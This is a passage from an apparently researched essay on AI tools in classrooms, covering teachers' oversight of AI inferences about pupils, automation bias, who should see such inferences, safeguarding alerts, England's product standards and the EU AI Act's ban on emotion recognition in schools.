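These were short proposals for apps that no one had built, and the teachers may have taken their own authority for granted. But a developer could follow the first proposal exactly and still build an app that labels a pupil's misconceptions and gives the teacher no way to change the label.

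Kadir and colleagues argue that a design has to specify which decision the teacher oversees, and that adding "human in the loop" once it is finished isn't enough. The teacher might choose which concepts to test, edit the feedback, review an inference, set the grade or decide who receives the information. Controlling one of these doesn't give the teacher control over the others.

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how teachers using Colleague AI's grading tool reviewed the AI's feedback and returned their own grades. Teachers could also let pupils see the AI's feedback immediately so that pupils could revise and resubmit their work. In those classes, the teacher still decided the final grade, but a mistaken comment could reach a pupil before any adult had read it.

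### Does a human check catch errors?

All of this assumes that a teacher who looks at a wrong inference will notice the error. There seems to be no controlled experiment that measures how many known errors schoolteachers catch, so the evidence on automation bias has to come mostly from studies of other people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they already viewed AI favourably. Both conditions could easily apply to a teacher who likes the software and has to go through three screens to change a label.

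Experts working on their own tasks seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Other studies with such experts did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies relied on online workers with no stake in the task, a weakness that Holstein and Aleven also noted. Teachers are closer to the experts, but a teacher with 170 summaries to get through has some of the same reasons to hurry as the online workers.

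A teacher using MathAIde told Guerino and colleagues about sometimes skipping the screen for checking the app's marking when working quickly at school. Because some answers were green, the teacher trusted that the pupil had got them right instead of checking them.

Some errors are also much easier to see than others. In the Colleague AI pilot, a teacher set an assessment worth 10 points and found that the AI had marked some pupils out of 20. A teacher would soon notice this. But a mark of 6 for work that deserved 8 looks ordinary, so a teacher would have to reread the work to find the error.

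*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) covers 117 teachers who used Tutoria, a platform that drafts comments on short written answers. The data cover Brazilian high-school chemistry and university computing. Teachers sent 78% of 1,349 drafts unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while roughly a tenth edited two-thirds or more. However, the average teacher handled fewer than 12 drafts, so some who never edited may have seen very few.

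When teachers edited drafts, they often shortened them. The average length of the edited drafts fell from 48 words to 41, and explanations often became simple corrections. This may have made the comments easier for pupils to read, or removed the useful part. A program could partly predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it. This might help direct teachers' attention, but it would point them to the drafts that teachers tend to change, which may not be the ones that are wrong.

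A trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025 comes closest to testing human approval of AI messages before they reach a child. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 to get either prewritten hints or live chat tutoring when they got a maths question wrong. Each tutoring session was randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or an AI model whose every message a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace.

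The 17 tutors approved 74% of the AI's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of their edits, 44% adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. About 20% changed the tone. A person in the conversation notices problems with pace and tone, which a count of factual errors would leave out.

After sessions with the supervised AI, pupils got the first question of the next topic right 66% of the time, compared with 61% after sessions with a human tutor alone. The difference was 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), so the supervised AI was probably at least as good as a human tutor alone, and may have been better.

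The trial doesn't show what the supervision contributed, because no pupils used the AI without it. The team found five factual errors and no harmful content, but apparently checked only the 926 messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the count would leave out any error that a tutor failed to notice in the other 2,691. The AI also had unusually good information, including the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The tutors' job during these sessions was to tutor by chat, whereas a classroom teacher would also be supervising 28 children.

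**Why the approval rate isn't enough.** A high approval rate could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were inattentive. The rate of overrides is just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims about pupils, 20 of them wrong, and a teacher changes 22. Assume that changing a wrong claim makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong:

| | Wrong claims fixed | Right claims spoiled | Right at the end |
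|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Teacher changes claims at random | 4 | 18 | 66 |
| Teacher mostly changes wrong claims | 15 | 7 | 88 |

Both teachers override 22% of the claims, but one makes the results much worse and the other makes them better. Neither the Tutoria study nor the Eedi trial measured which teacher its reviewers more closely resembled. To find out, researchers would need summaries they already know to be true or false. They could give a group of maths teachers the same 20 summaries, five of them false, and count both the false ones the teachers catch and the true ones they reject. Giving only half of the teachers a link to the pupil's words would show whether the link improves accuracy as well as confidence.

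Until someone does this, schools can reduce the AI's influence on important judgements. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end, so that it doesn't anchor the person's own. Tutoria already works somewhat like this. The teacher marks an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI drafts a comment. Judging first takes longer, so a teacher couldn't do it for every chat. It would be reasonable before a child moves to a lower maths group, and for a few ordinary summaries each week, where the teacher would learn something about the tool or the child from any disagreement.

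## Who should see an inference about a child?

The "lost interest" label from the girl's chat could reach her teacher's dashboard within seconds. The software could also show it to the girl, her parents, next year's maths teacher, the head, or an employee of the software company. Her class teacher can check the label by walking over to her desk. The others usually can't, though they may have good reasons to look. Most earlier research on classroom AI had asked only teachers what they wanted, but two small studies also asked pupils.

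### What American pupils and teachers wanted in 2019

*Designing for Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) reports on one-to-one sessions with ten teachers and 14 pupils from middle schools in two large American cities. All of them had used adaptive learning software in class. They read storyboards, short comic strips that each showed something a classroom AI tool might do. They rated each idea as positive, neutral or negative, and then saw what earlier participants had said about it. Anyone could write a new storyboard for later participants to rate, so pupils and teachers who never met could respond to each other's ideas. Together, they considered 24 ideas.

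Teachers were enthusiastic about live alerts that a pupil was frustrated, misbehaving or doing especially well. Pupils liked the teacher finding out that they needed help, but one called alerts about emotions "really creepy", and another said that an alert about misbehaviour was like the AI "ratting out the child". Pupils proposed several ways to limit the alerts. Their favourite idea of all was for the system to ask a pupil's permission, case by case, before showing the teacher certain kinds of information. Teachers generally agreed that it should ask before sharing a pupil's feelings. One pupil suggested that the system also ask how the teacher should react, because pupils sometimes want a teacher to know how they feel without doing anything about it.

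Neither teachers nor pupils wanted pupils to be able to hide everything. A pupil had proposed this, but it was the least popular idea among teachers and the third least popular among pupils. One pupil said that a child who was really struggling shouldn't have that option. Pupils did want a say over some inferences, mainly those about feelings.

Pupils and teachers disagreed about what should happen when a pupil disputes the software's estimate of what the pupil knows. Pupils liked the idea of the teacher deciding, since the teacher knows them better than the software does. Teachers put this among their least favourite ideas. One would trust the software, and another worried that a pupil would see it as setting one teacher against another. Some suggested a short quiz instead. That would probably be quicker and fairer for a skill such as adding fractions, but someone would still have to judge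 whether a pupil had lost interest, because a quiz can't settle that.

### What German pupils and teachers wanted in 2026

Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, interviewed 16 pupils aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany. Each person saw eight storyboards in which either the pupil or the AI had full control over one thing, such as the choice of tasks or the sharing of data. Every story had a good ending and a bad one. The researchers then compared 438 narrow themes and found 55 pairs in which pupils and teachers had talked about the same topic. This comparison is more detailed than the 2019 study's, but the researchers dropped pupils' themes that had no match, so some worries that only pupils raised may be missing.

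Pupils wanted to keep their data from parents and classmates but would share it with their own teacher. A 13-year-old said that nobody can help a pupil who keeps everything private. Pupils also wanted to know what the system shared, with whom, and how those people used it.

Teachers wanted to see the inferences and were generally reluctant to let pupils decide whether they could. One teacher expected struggling pupils in particular to refuse, which would spoil the overview of the class. Suppose eight pupils in a class of 28 are struggling, and five of those eight opt out along with two of the other 20. The dashboard would then show 21 pupils, three of them struggling, so the share of struggling pupils would appear to be 14% instead of 29%. The teacher would see no inferences about five of the pupils who most needed help.

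Teachers differed on how much to tell pupils. One thought pupils would accept monitoring if someone explained it, as with the screen monitoring already used in the school's computer room. Another preferred that a pupil not know about an alert, because the pupil might work under less pressure without knowing.

The pupils' willingness to share depended on trust. Many teachers feared that pupils would trust the AI more than them, whereas the pupils said they trusted human teachers more. But the teachers and pupils in the study had no known connection, and one 16-year-old disliked a current teacher and so hardly talked to them. A pupil in that position may not want to share much even with "my own teacher".

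### Why would pupils want control but not notice?

In 2019, one of the ideas pupils liked least was that the system would notify them whenever it alerted their teacher. A teacher had proposed this to make the alerts more open. One pupil said it would cause anxiety, and that pupils shouldn't know about the alert if the system wasn't going to ask permission. The German pupils, however, wanted to know what the system shared about them.

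The most likely explanation is that these are different kinds of notice. The 2019 idea was to notify pupils during a lesson that an alert had already gone out, when they could do nothing but wait for the teacher. The German pupils were talking about knowing in general what the system collects and who sees it, which a school could explain at the start of the school year. A pupil can reasonably want that explanation without wanting a message about every alert.

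Whether pupils had a choice probably matters too, because information is more welcome when a person can act on it. The objection a pupil raised in 2019 applied only if the system wasn't asking permission, and one of the German storyboards gave pupils full control over their data.

Experience with such software may also contribute to the difference. All the American participants had used adaptive software, and 21 of the 24 had used an AI tutor, so they could imagine the messages appearing. Nagashima and colleagues chose storyboards partly because most German pupils and teachers had never used such systems in class. The German pupils may also have been older on average, and seven years of news about data and AI could have changed what pupils expect. With 14 pupils in one study and 16 in the other, chance could account for some of the difference. An experiment could separate the first two explanations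 by giving some pupils a general notice and others a live one, each with or without the power to refuse.

Until someone runs it, a school could explain at the start of the year which inferences go to whom, ask pupils before sharing inferences about their feelings, and let them look up past alerts. It shouldn't treat the 2019 result as permission to keep inferences secret. If pupils would be upset to learn of an alert, that is also a reason to ask whether the system should send it.

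### Keeping information within its purpose

Preferences can't settle every case, because groups disagree and nobody has asked them about most combinations of viewer and inference. One principle that can help is that information should stay within the purpose and relationship in which it arose unless there is a good reason to move it. This is the central idea of *contextual integrity*, which *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed to explain what was wrong with surveillance in public places. *The danger of contextual integrity* calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

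The theory doesn't equate privacy with secrecy. A girl who tells her maths teacher that she is lost gives up no privacy, because pupils are supposed to tell teachers such things. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features. Changing just one can make an acceptable flow objectionable:

| Feature | In the fractions lesson | A change that might make it objectionable |
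|---|---|---|
| Subject | The girl | Her teacher, if the school uses her results to judge the teaching |
| Sender | The tutoring system | A classmate who saw the dashboard |
| Recipient | Her maths teacher | A future employer |
| Type of information | "Has not mastered adding fractions" | "Frustrated" |
| Condition on passing it on | Only to help her learn | For sale |

The last feature covers conditions such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty, and can include reciprocity. Nissenbaum points out that people can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through a street camera, in response to defenders of the camera who may argue that any passer-by could see the same people. A dashboard differs from a teacher looking over a child's shoulder in the same way. That may be part of why pupils who are used to teachers walking around found some live alerts creepy.

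The type of information matters especially for AI, because a rule that suits a record may not suit an inference drawn from it. Nissenbaum gives the example of the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchase records to work out who was pregnant. Customers might accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows about a pregnancy. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) makes the same point about AI models more generally. In a classroom, a pupil may be happy for a teacher to see her answers and pauses but not an inference that she is frustrated, so the school needs a separate rule for the inference.

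When a new flow of information breaks with established practice, Nissenbaum weighs the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, children have to get things wrong to learn, but a boy who thinks every wrong answer will reach his parents may copy from a friend, which gives his teacher a false picture of what he knows.

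Nissenbaum's theory has a weakness in schools because it starts with a presumption in favour of established practice. She concedes that a practice may be established because it suits powerful people, who in a school are the adults. The presumption would favour a teacher's traditional access to everything over a pupil's new request for a say in who sees inferences about their feelings, unless the school also examined the purposes and interests involved.

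Software can enforce rules of this kind. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, surveyed more than 450 people about privacy at universities and turned their answers into rules that a computer could check. One such rule lets a professor tell a student the student's own grade if the student asks. Their method can also check for contradictions, including cases where someone indirectly receives information that a rule bars them from seeing. For example, a school might bar parents from the live dashboard while the app on the child's tablet shows the same labels at home.

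### The child and her classmates

The girl has a strong claim to see what the software concludes about her, because she lives with the consequences. She may also be the only person who knows why she stopped typing. But a label can discourage a child, and a young one may take "not mastered" as final. She should see the conclusion about her work together with the answers behind it. Unlike "low ability", a statement such as "Your last four answers on adding fractions were marked wrong" gives her something to check, including the reversed fraction.

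One of the 2019 pupils' favourite ideas was for the software to suggest that a stuck pupil ask for help, and to notify the teacher only if the pupil ignored the suggestion and stayed stuck for a few minutes. Some teachers wanted to know immediately, because carrying on alone clearly hadn't worked. One possible compromise was for the software to notify the teacher straight away that it had suggested asking for help and the pupil had done something else.

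The child should probably see an inference about her feelings in the form of a question, such as whether she wants the teacher to know that she is finding this hard. Pupils and teachers both disliked the idea of automatic encouragement for frustrated pupils. One pupil wanted the AI to give only facts and no emotional responses.

Classmates have a much weaker claim to see these inferences. The best argument for showing them anything is that pupils can help each other. A pupil in the 2019 study proposed displaying everyone's mastered skills so that children could choose a tutor, but both groups rejected the idea, mostly because they expected teasing. Pupils did like another version, in which the system sent a struggling pupil a list of suggested tutors and the pupil chose whom to ask. That version uses estimates of classmates' skills without displaying them, so it reveals much less than a public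 display would, though a child who never appears on anyone's list may still guess why.

Classmates can also learn about an alert by watching the teacher. If the teacher looks at a tablet and walks straight to one desk, pupils nearby can guess why. A German teacher worried about this kind of suspicion and suggested moving around the room and checking in with pupils from time to time. American pupils and teachers both liked an "invisible hand raise", a private request for help that only the teacher could see. One pupil said it was hard to ask questions when everyone thought of you as the smart one. But one German teacher found a virtual hand raise artificial and wanted more ordinary conversation.

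### The class teacher and other teachers

The class teacher can act on most inferences while they still matter. A teacher interviewed by Riahi and colleagues wanted to see who was ahead, who was behind and which step of a worksheet each pupil had reached. That justifies giving the teacher access to inferences about skills and alerts that a child is stuck, as well as the pupils' answers on which both are based.

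Chats are harder, because a child may tell a chatbot things she would never put in work for marking. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that routine access to full transcripts could discourage students from asking for help, and recommends short summaries of each session. Teachers need the pupil's words to check a summary, so a reasonable compromise is to let them open the messages behind a particular claim, and the full chat only when those messages aren't enough. The software could log each time someone opens a full chat, so that pupils know the teacher isn't reading everything.

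Alerts about misuse should describe only what the child did. An alert such as "seven hints in three minutes" would still have sent the teacher to the colour-blind pupil who relied on hints, without accusing the pupil of misuse.

Sharing inferences with other teachers could provide continuity. Next year's maths teacher could avoid spending September finding out who can add fractions, and a substitute could pick up where the class teacher left off. But an old label may shape what a new teacher expects of a child before they meet. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Han, Coghlan and colleagues, 2025) reports this fear among university students in Australia and China, who wrote 65 stories about imagined AI classrooms. One called it a "verdict before trial", and others expected teachers to lose confidence in them or treat them differently. These were adults imagining what might happen, so their stories show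 that the worry is plausible but not how often it comes true. The problem could be worse for children, who have less freedom to leave a class or challenge a teacher.

The German pupils' preference for sharing only with their own teachers doesn't settle the matter, since next year's maths teacher will also be one of their teachers. A sensible limit would be to pass on recent, dated estimates in the same subject and leave out labels about behaviour and feelings. A history teacher has little use for "has not mastered adding fractions", and even less for "gives up easily in maths". (A later section considers how long such inferences should last.)

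### Parents' claim to know

Parents are responsible for their child in a way that no teacher is, and they know things the school doesn't, such as whether she slept badly or her brother did her homework. They can also help at home if they know what she is stuck on. Some parents find out only by accident that a school uses AI at all. In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (2025), one parent described learning about it only when a daughter in high school wanted help checking her work.

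What parents want to see depends on how one asks. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), researchers interviewed 24 American parents about their children's general use of chatbots, not about school tools:

| What parents wanted | Parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Alerts about worrying activity | 20 |
| Full transcripts afterwards | 13 |
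| Summaries afterwards | 8 |
| To be there throughout | 1 |

Some parents wanted more than one of these, and what they wanted depended more on the child's age and personality than on the topic. The researchers had picked conversations that parents found realistic but disagreed about, including one in which a child asks how to start a small fire without getting caught, so parents might want fewer alerts about schoolwork such as fractions. Parents also seem to want more monitoring than they do, since ten of the 21 whose children had used a chatbot weren't monitoring that use.

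Even with alarming examples, hardly any parents wanted to watch all the time. In the 2019 study, a teacher suggested letting parents watch during class, hoping that parents of misbehaving pupils would see that the teacher was trying. One other teacher liked the idea, but teachers and pupils generally didn't. One pupil said that a safe classroom depends on trusting that its data stays there. Some pupils feared that parents or even future employers would use the data against them.

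Contextual integrity supports a parent's claim to know how their child is getting on, since schools have long sent reports home for that purpose. But a report contains a teacher's considered judgement after weeks of work, while a live feed sends each of the AI's passing guesses to someone who can't see the lesson. A parent might text their daughter about being "idle" while she is drawing fraction bars on paper. Although the parent receives both the report and the feed, they contain different information and affect learning differently.

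A regular summary of a child's skills, with examples of her work on request, would serve her parents better. If the school has acted on an inference, for example by moving her to a lower group, her parents should see the evidence and any correction, because they may want to challenge the decision. A 7-year-old's parents may need more detail than a 17-year-old's. Parents may also have a legal right to records that the dashboard doesn't show them, as a later section explains.

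Parents also care who else sees information about their child. One parent quoted in *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* wanted to know who had access to a child's data, and wanted it used only to help the child improve. A teacher told Riahi and colleagues that parents might object even to teachers constantly watching what their child was doing.

### School leaders and the judging of teachers

A head teacher mostly needs totals to decide where to send a teaching assistant, whether the software is worth its price and whether it works equally well for different groups of pupils. Knowing that 40 of 150 seventh-graders are stuck on fractions is enough to plan extra lessons, and the teachers can choose who attends. Predictions that a pupil may drop out are an exception, because the head or a counsellor would need the child's name and the reasons for the prediction to arrange help.

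Problems arise when leaders use the same figures to judge teachers. Teachers in the 2019 study worried that administrators would interpret classroom data out of context. One said the data was very useful for teaching but didn't want to be judged for failing to reach every pupil when the whole class was stuck. For example, if 20 of 28 pupils are stuck and each needs three minutes of help, a teacher can reach only 13 of them in a 40-minute lesson. A report would then show seven unanswered alerts, however well the teacher worked.

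In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient may be entitled to see pupils' results, but the subject has changed from the pupils to their teacher, because a claim about what the pupils know is now a claim about how well the teacher teaches. The use has changed too, and Nissenbaum says her theory may need to add "use" as a feature. An estimate designed to choose a child's next problem hasn't been tested as a measure of teaching.

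Judging teachers this way could also give school leaders worse data about both pupils and teachers. A teacher whose appraisal depends on mastery rates has a reason to set easier problems or to change "not mastered" to "mastered". The power to override an inference is meant to protect children, but it would become a way for teachers to improve their own figures.

There is a serious argument for letting school leaders see this information, because some teachers do neglect some pupils and leaders have a duty to notice. Pupils in 2019 liked the idea of a system that would remind teachers of pupils they hadn't visited recently. Most teachers liked it too, but a few felt judged, even though only they would see the reminder. They would presumably object more to a report to the head. A leader who sees a possible problem in the totals can visit the lesson and ask the teacher, who may explain that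 everyone was stuck that day. Leaders can also check the software by looking at how often teachers override it, without seeing teachers' names.

### The supplier

The company that runs the software usually has to process pupils' records to draw the inferences. It also needs some of those records to fix faults and to check whether its detectors are wrong more often for particular groups. That check can require sensitive information, such as which pupils are learning English, so a rule that gave the company as little data as possible could also leave unfair errors undetected.

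None of this requires employees to browse named children's results or justifies using an inference for advertising. Removing names helps, but Nissenbaum notes that people have repeatedly been identifiable in supposedly anonymous data once someone combined it with other sources. A supplier can also be sold, and according to Nissenbaum, nearly all privacy policies allow the buyer to receive the company's data. A school could require the supplier to delete inferences about its pupils before any sale, or run the software on its own servers, as the Arcadia researchers did with their recordings.

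### Who sees what

A school could apply these conclusions through *role-based access*, where permissions depend on a person's job in relation to the child. In the table below, **E** marks a rule that rests at least partly on what schoolchildren, teachers or parents told researchers, and **J** marks one that rests on judgement. Only eight of the 28 cells have any such evidence, and it concerns what small groups of people wanted, not what happened to children when a school adopted the rule. Signs that a child may be in danger need different rules, which the next section covers.

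| Viewer | Skill: "has not mastered adding fractions" | Behaviour: "stuck" or "misusing hints" | Feeling: "frustrated" | Prediction: "may drop out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child | **E**: Yes, with her answers | **E**: Yes, as a suggestion to get help | **E**: As a question about whether to tell the teacher | **J**: From an adult who can explain it and offer help |
| Classmates | **E**: No | **J**: No | **J**: No | **J**: No |
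| Class teacher | **E**: Yes, with her answers | **E**: Yes if she is stuck. **J**: For misuse, describe only what she did | **E**: If she agrees | **J**: If the teacher is part of the help |
| Other teachers | **J**: Recent estimates, for those who teach her the subject | **J**: No | **J**: No | **J**: If they are part of the help |
| School leaders | **J**: Totals without names | **J**: Totals without names | **J**: No | **J**: Names, for staff who arrange help |
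| Parents | **J**: Regular summary, with examples on request | **E**: No live viewing. **J**: The teacher's account if it continues | **J**: From the teacher, after talking to her | **J**: Yes, with the reasons and the help on offer |
| Supplier | **J**: Only to run, repair and test the software | **J**: Only to run, repair and test the software | **J**: Only if the school has chosen to use this feature | **J**: Only to run, repair and test the software |

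## Who should be told about a child's feelings or safety?

Suppose the girl from the fractions lesson types "I can't do this any more" to her maths chatbot. She probably means the fractions, but she might be suicidal, and if nobody notices, she could die. A missed gap in her maths would set her back a few lessons at most.

The harm of missing a child in danger is a reason to alert someone at the slightest sign, but false alarms about safety also do more harm than false alarms about schoolwork. A mistaken alert that a child is stuck takes up half a minute of a teacher's time, while a mistaken safety alert can lead to a call to the child's parents, a compulsory mental-health examination or an arrest. Since few pupils are in danger at any one time, even a good detector will usually raise more false alarms than true ones, and a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms only by missing more children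 in danger. A school therefore has to choose carefully who gets the alert first and what that person can do before involving anyone else.

The *safeguarding lead*, the member of staff responsible for child protection, is often a better person to tell first than the class teacher. English schools call this person the Designated Safeguarding Lead. The lead can speak to the child alone and should know when to involve parents or outside services. A teacher with 27 other pupils in the room can't have a private conversation and may have little training in child protection. The child may also especially not want the teacher to know, or may even be writing about the teacher. The teacher can still help, for instance by telling the lead that the child says the same thing about every worksheet.

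### How England's standards divide the information

England has published a fairly detailed scheme of this kind. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards, updated on 19 January 2026, mainly for companies that supply AI tools to schools. For tools that pupils use, the standards send different information to different people:

| What the product picks up | Who is told | What they receive |
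|---|---|---|
| Time spent using it | Teacher | Figures for each pupil |
| Requests for it to do the pupil's thinking | Teacher | How often pupils asked, and how much of the thinking it did |
| Personal or emotional messages | Teacher | The level and nature of the engagement, without the messages |
| Attempts to reach harmful content | "Local supervisors" and the pupil | An alert for staff; an explanation and sources of support for the pupil |
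| A disclosure that suggests a child-protection problem | "Local supervisors", and the safeguarding lead if the risk is high | An alert, within an agreed time |
| Repeated disclosures, or signs of emotional dependence on the product | Safeguarding lead | A notification |
| Signs of distress | The pupil, the safeguarding lead or both | Support pages for the pupil; a flag for the lead |

The supplier must also get the safeguarding lead's contact details during setup and confirm them before anyone can use the product. Otherwise, an urgent alert could go to someone who has left the school.

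Under this scheme, the girl's teacher might learn that she used the chatbot for 35 minutes, asked it for complete answers six times and had a high level of personal engagement. The teacher wouldn't see her words, even if she had told it about a fight at home. The first two figures are useful for teaching. The third is hard to interpret, because "high" could mean a family crisis or a long story about a football match. The teacher can't check which it was, but can still ask her how she is. Teachers normally need to see a pupil's words to judge a claim about her, but here her privacy seems more important, provided that the lead can open the messages.

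The division is less clear than the table suggests, because "local supervisors" could include the class teacher, and the standards also ask for reports that flag worrying cases for "teacher or safeguarding review". A school would have to decide which kind of review applies. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* shows that the university and the Department were still collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice after the standards were published.

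### Detecting feelings without asking about them

Under the standards, prompts in a supplier's product should stick to learning and "should not elicit personal or affective disclosures". Suppliers should also detect distress from negative emotional language, mentions of self-harm or mental illness, phrases such as "no one will help", a spike in use at night, and repeated refusal to end a session.

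The two instructions are compatible. A good maths teacher doesn't quiz pupils about their home lives but does react if one says something alarming. The standards are meant to prevent children from becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which would be more likely if it regularly asked a lonely 12-year-old how she felt.

Ambiguous messages are the difficult case. One question would probably settle what the girl meant by "I can't do this any more", but it would invite the kind of disclosure that the product isn't supposed to elicit.

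Alongside, a wellbeing chatbot that some schools offer to pupils, checks its concerns with the pupil before alerting school staff. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, its software screens everything a pupil types for signs of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment. If it finds any, the chatbot says it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it understood correctly. A pupil who says yes chooses from a list of problems. If the problem is severe, the system emails and texts school staff while the pupil answers questions about how serious it is, gets directions to a crisis line and works through a safety plan. If the pupil instead says the chatbot misunderstood, one of the company's clinical staff reads the chat within 24 hours.

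That last step is sensible because a child in danger may deny it, but 24 hours is a long time for a child who has done so. Pupils also open a wellbeing chatbot expecting to talk about their feelings. A maths chatbot that followed the English standards strictly would direct the girl to a person and perhaps flag her message to the lead without finding out what she meant. The lead would then have to ask her. A trained adult is better placed to ask than a chatbot, but every ambiguous message would add to the lead's work.

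The signs on the list are also broad. "I hate fractions" counts as negative emotional language, and a spike in use at night may mean only that homework is due. The standards allow for this by calling for a graded response, in which a mild sign might bring up only a support page. Whether a sign leads to a flag then depends largely on where the supplier sets the boundary between the two responses.

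### The EU's ban on inferring emotions in schools

European Union law restricts some of these inferences no matter who receives them. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

The article doesn't mention faces or voices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to inferences from *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's body or distinctive ways of moving, including their face, voice, posture, eye movements, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" so that the Act's rules on emotion recognition have a similar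 scope. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Suppose the girl goes to school in the EU, has a laptop with a webcam, and is fed up with fractions:

| What the software uses | What it concludes | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | "Frowning" | Outside the ban, if it goes no further |
| Webcam | "Frustrated" | Banned |
| Webcam | "Losing interest" | Banned |
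| Webcam | "Tired" | Outside the ban, because tiredness is a physical state |
| Typing rhythm | "Frustrated" | Banned |
| The typed words "this is stupid, I give up" | "Frustrated" | Outside the ban |

So software can't lawfully use webcam images to label her "frustrated" on her teacher's screen, but a language model can do so from her chat messages, at least under this article. It is less clear whether software can infer frustration from long pauses and wrong answers. A pause between answers is probably not biometric data, but the guidelines don't discuss it, and a supplier that measured the gaps between individual keystrokes would have a much weaker case that its data isn't biometric.

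There are reasonable arguments for treating words differently from faces. The girl chooses what to type, but she can't easily control her face for a whole lesson. A teacher can also read "this is stupid, I give up" and judge what it means, but can't do much with a score calculated from a video frame. However, one reason for the ban is that schools have power over vulnerable pupils, and that applies equally to software that reads their chats. A girl who doesn't know that anyone analyses her messages hasn't really chosen to reveal anything. If she dislikes automatic frustration alerts, as American pupils did in the 2019 storyboard study, she would probably dislike them whether her face or her messages triggered them.

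The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception allows therapeutic use only with certified medical devices, and the guidelines give the example of helping pupils with autism. It doesn't cover monitoring pupils' wellbeing or motivation, or a system meant to detect depression. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. A school must have an explicit need, check whether something less intrusive would work, limit how long it uses the system and on whom, and not use the data for anything else.

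Under this rule, a school couldn't watch every pupil by webcam for signs of depression, even if it called this a safety measure. The rule wouldn't prevent the school from scanning pupils' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts, though other laws would still apply.

The scope of the ban is unclear in places. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* asks whether it covers intentions, such as dropping out or committing suicide, because the article mentions only emotions. The paper is also unsure whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function. One of the Commission's examples suggests that it does, because exam software that tracks pupils' eyes is acceptable only if it does not also detect anxiety. A more serious doubt is over the definition of biometric data, which EU data protection law defines more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that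 can identify a person. If a court used that narrower definition, many systems that read emotions from faces could escape the ban.

### Can software read emotions from a face?

The ban has scientific as well as political reasons behind it. The Act's introductory text refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and names three shortcomings, which the example of the girl's webcam can illustrate. *Limited reliability* means she may not frown when she is frustrated, or may frown one day and laugh the next. *Lack of specificity* means a frown could have another cause, such as concentration or the sun in her eyes. *Limited generalisability* means a system that works on one group of people may fail on another, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

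The dispute is mostly about whether software can infer emotion from expression. Software may detect a frown quite well and still be wrong about what it means. The Commission cites a 2019 article by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues on the difficulty of inferring emotion from facial movements. It also accepts that emotion recognition systems can be useful in medicine and safety, and cites research on their use with autistic people.

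Both sides could be partly right, because an expression can carry some information without justifying a label. Suppose one pupil in ten is frustrated, and frustrated pupils frown twice as often as the others. A frown would then raise the chance that a pupil is frustrated from 10% to 18%. That might be a reason for a teacher to glance over, but a dashboard that labelled every frowning pupil "frustrated" would be wrong more than four times out of five. To measure the real figures, researchers would need to know what each child felt, and the child's own account is probably the best evidence of that.

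### What is known about detecting distress in children's messages?

A child's writing can show her feelings more clearly than her face, because she can say outright that she wants to die. It is harder to interpret jokes, song lyrics, short stories, homework about a sad novel, and writing by children who hide what they feel.

There is little public evidence on how accurately software separates these. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* studied parents who use MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's phone and alerts the parents directly. The app has flagged more than 1.5 million possible cases of imminent suicide risk, but nobody outside the company has validated its alerts, and the researchers couldn't see how the algorithm works. *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press report (Lurye, 2025), found much the same with school software.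 The companies don't disclose their rates of false alerts, so the public can learn them only where a school keeps its own count.

Missed cases are even harder to count than false alerts, because a school can review its alerts but has no list of the children in danger whom the software never flagged.

### How monitoring software routes an alert

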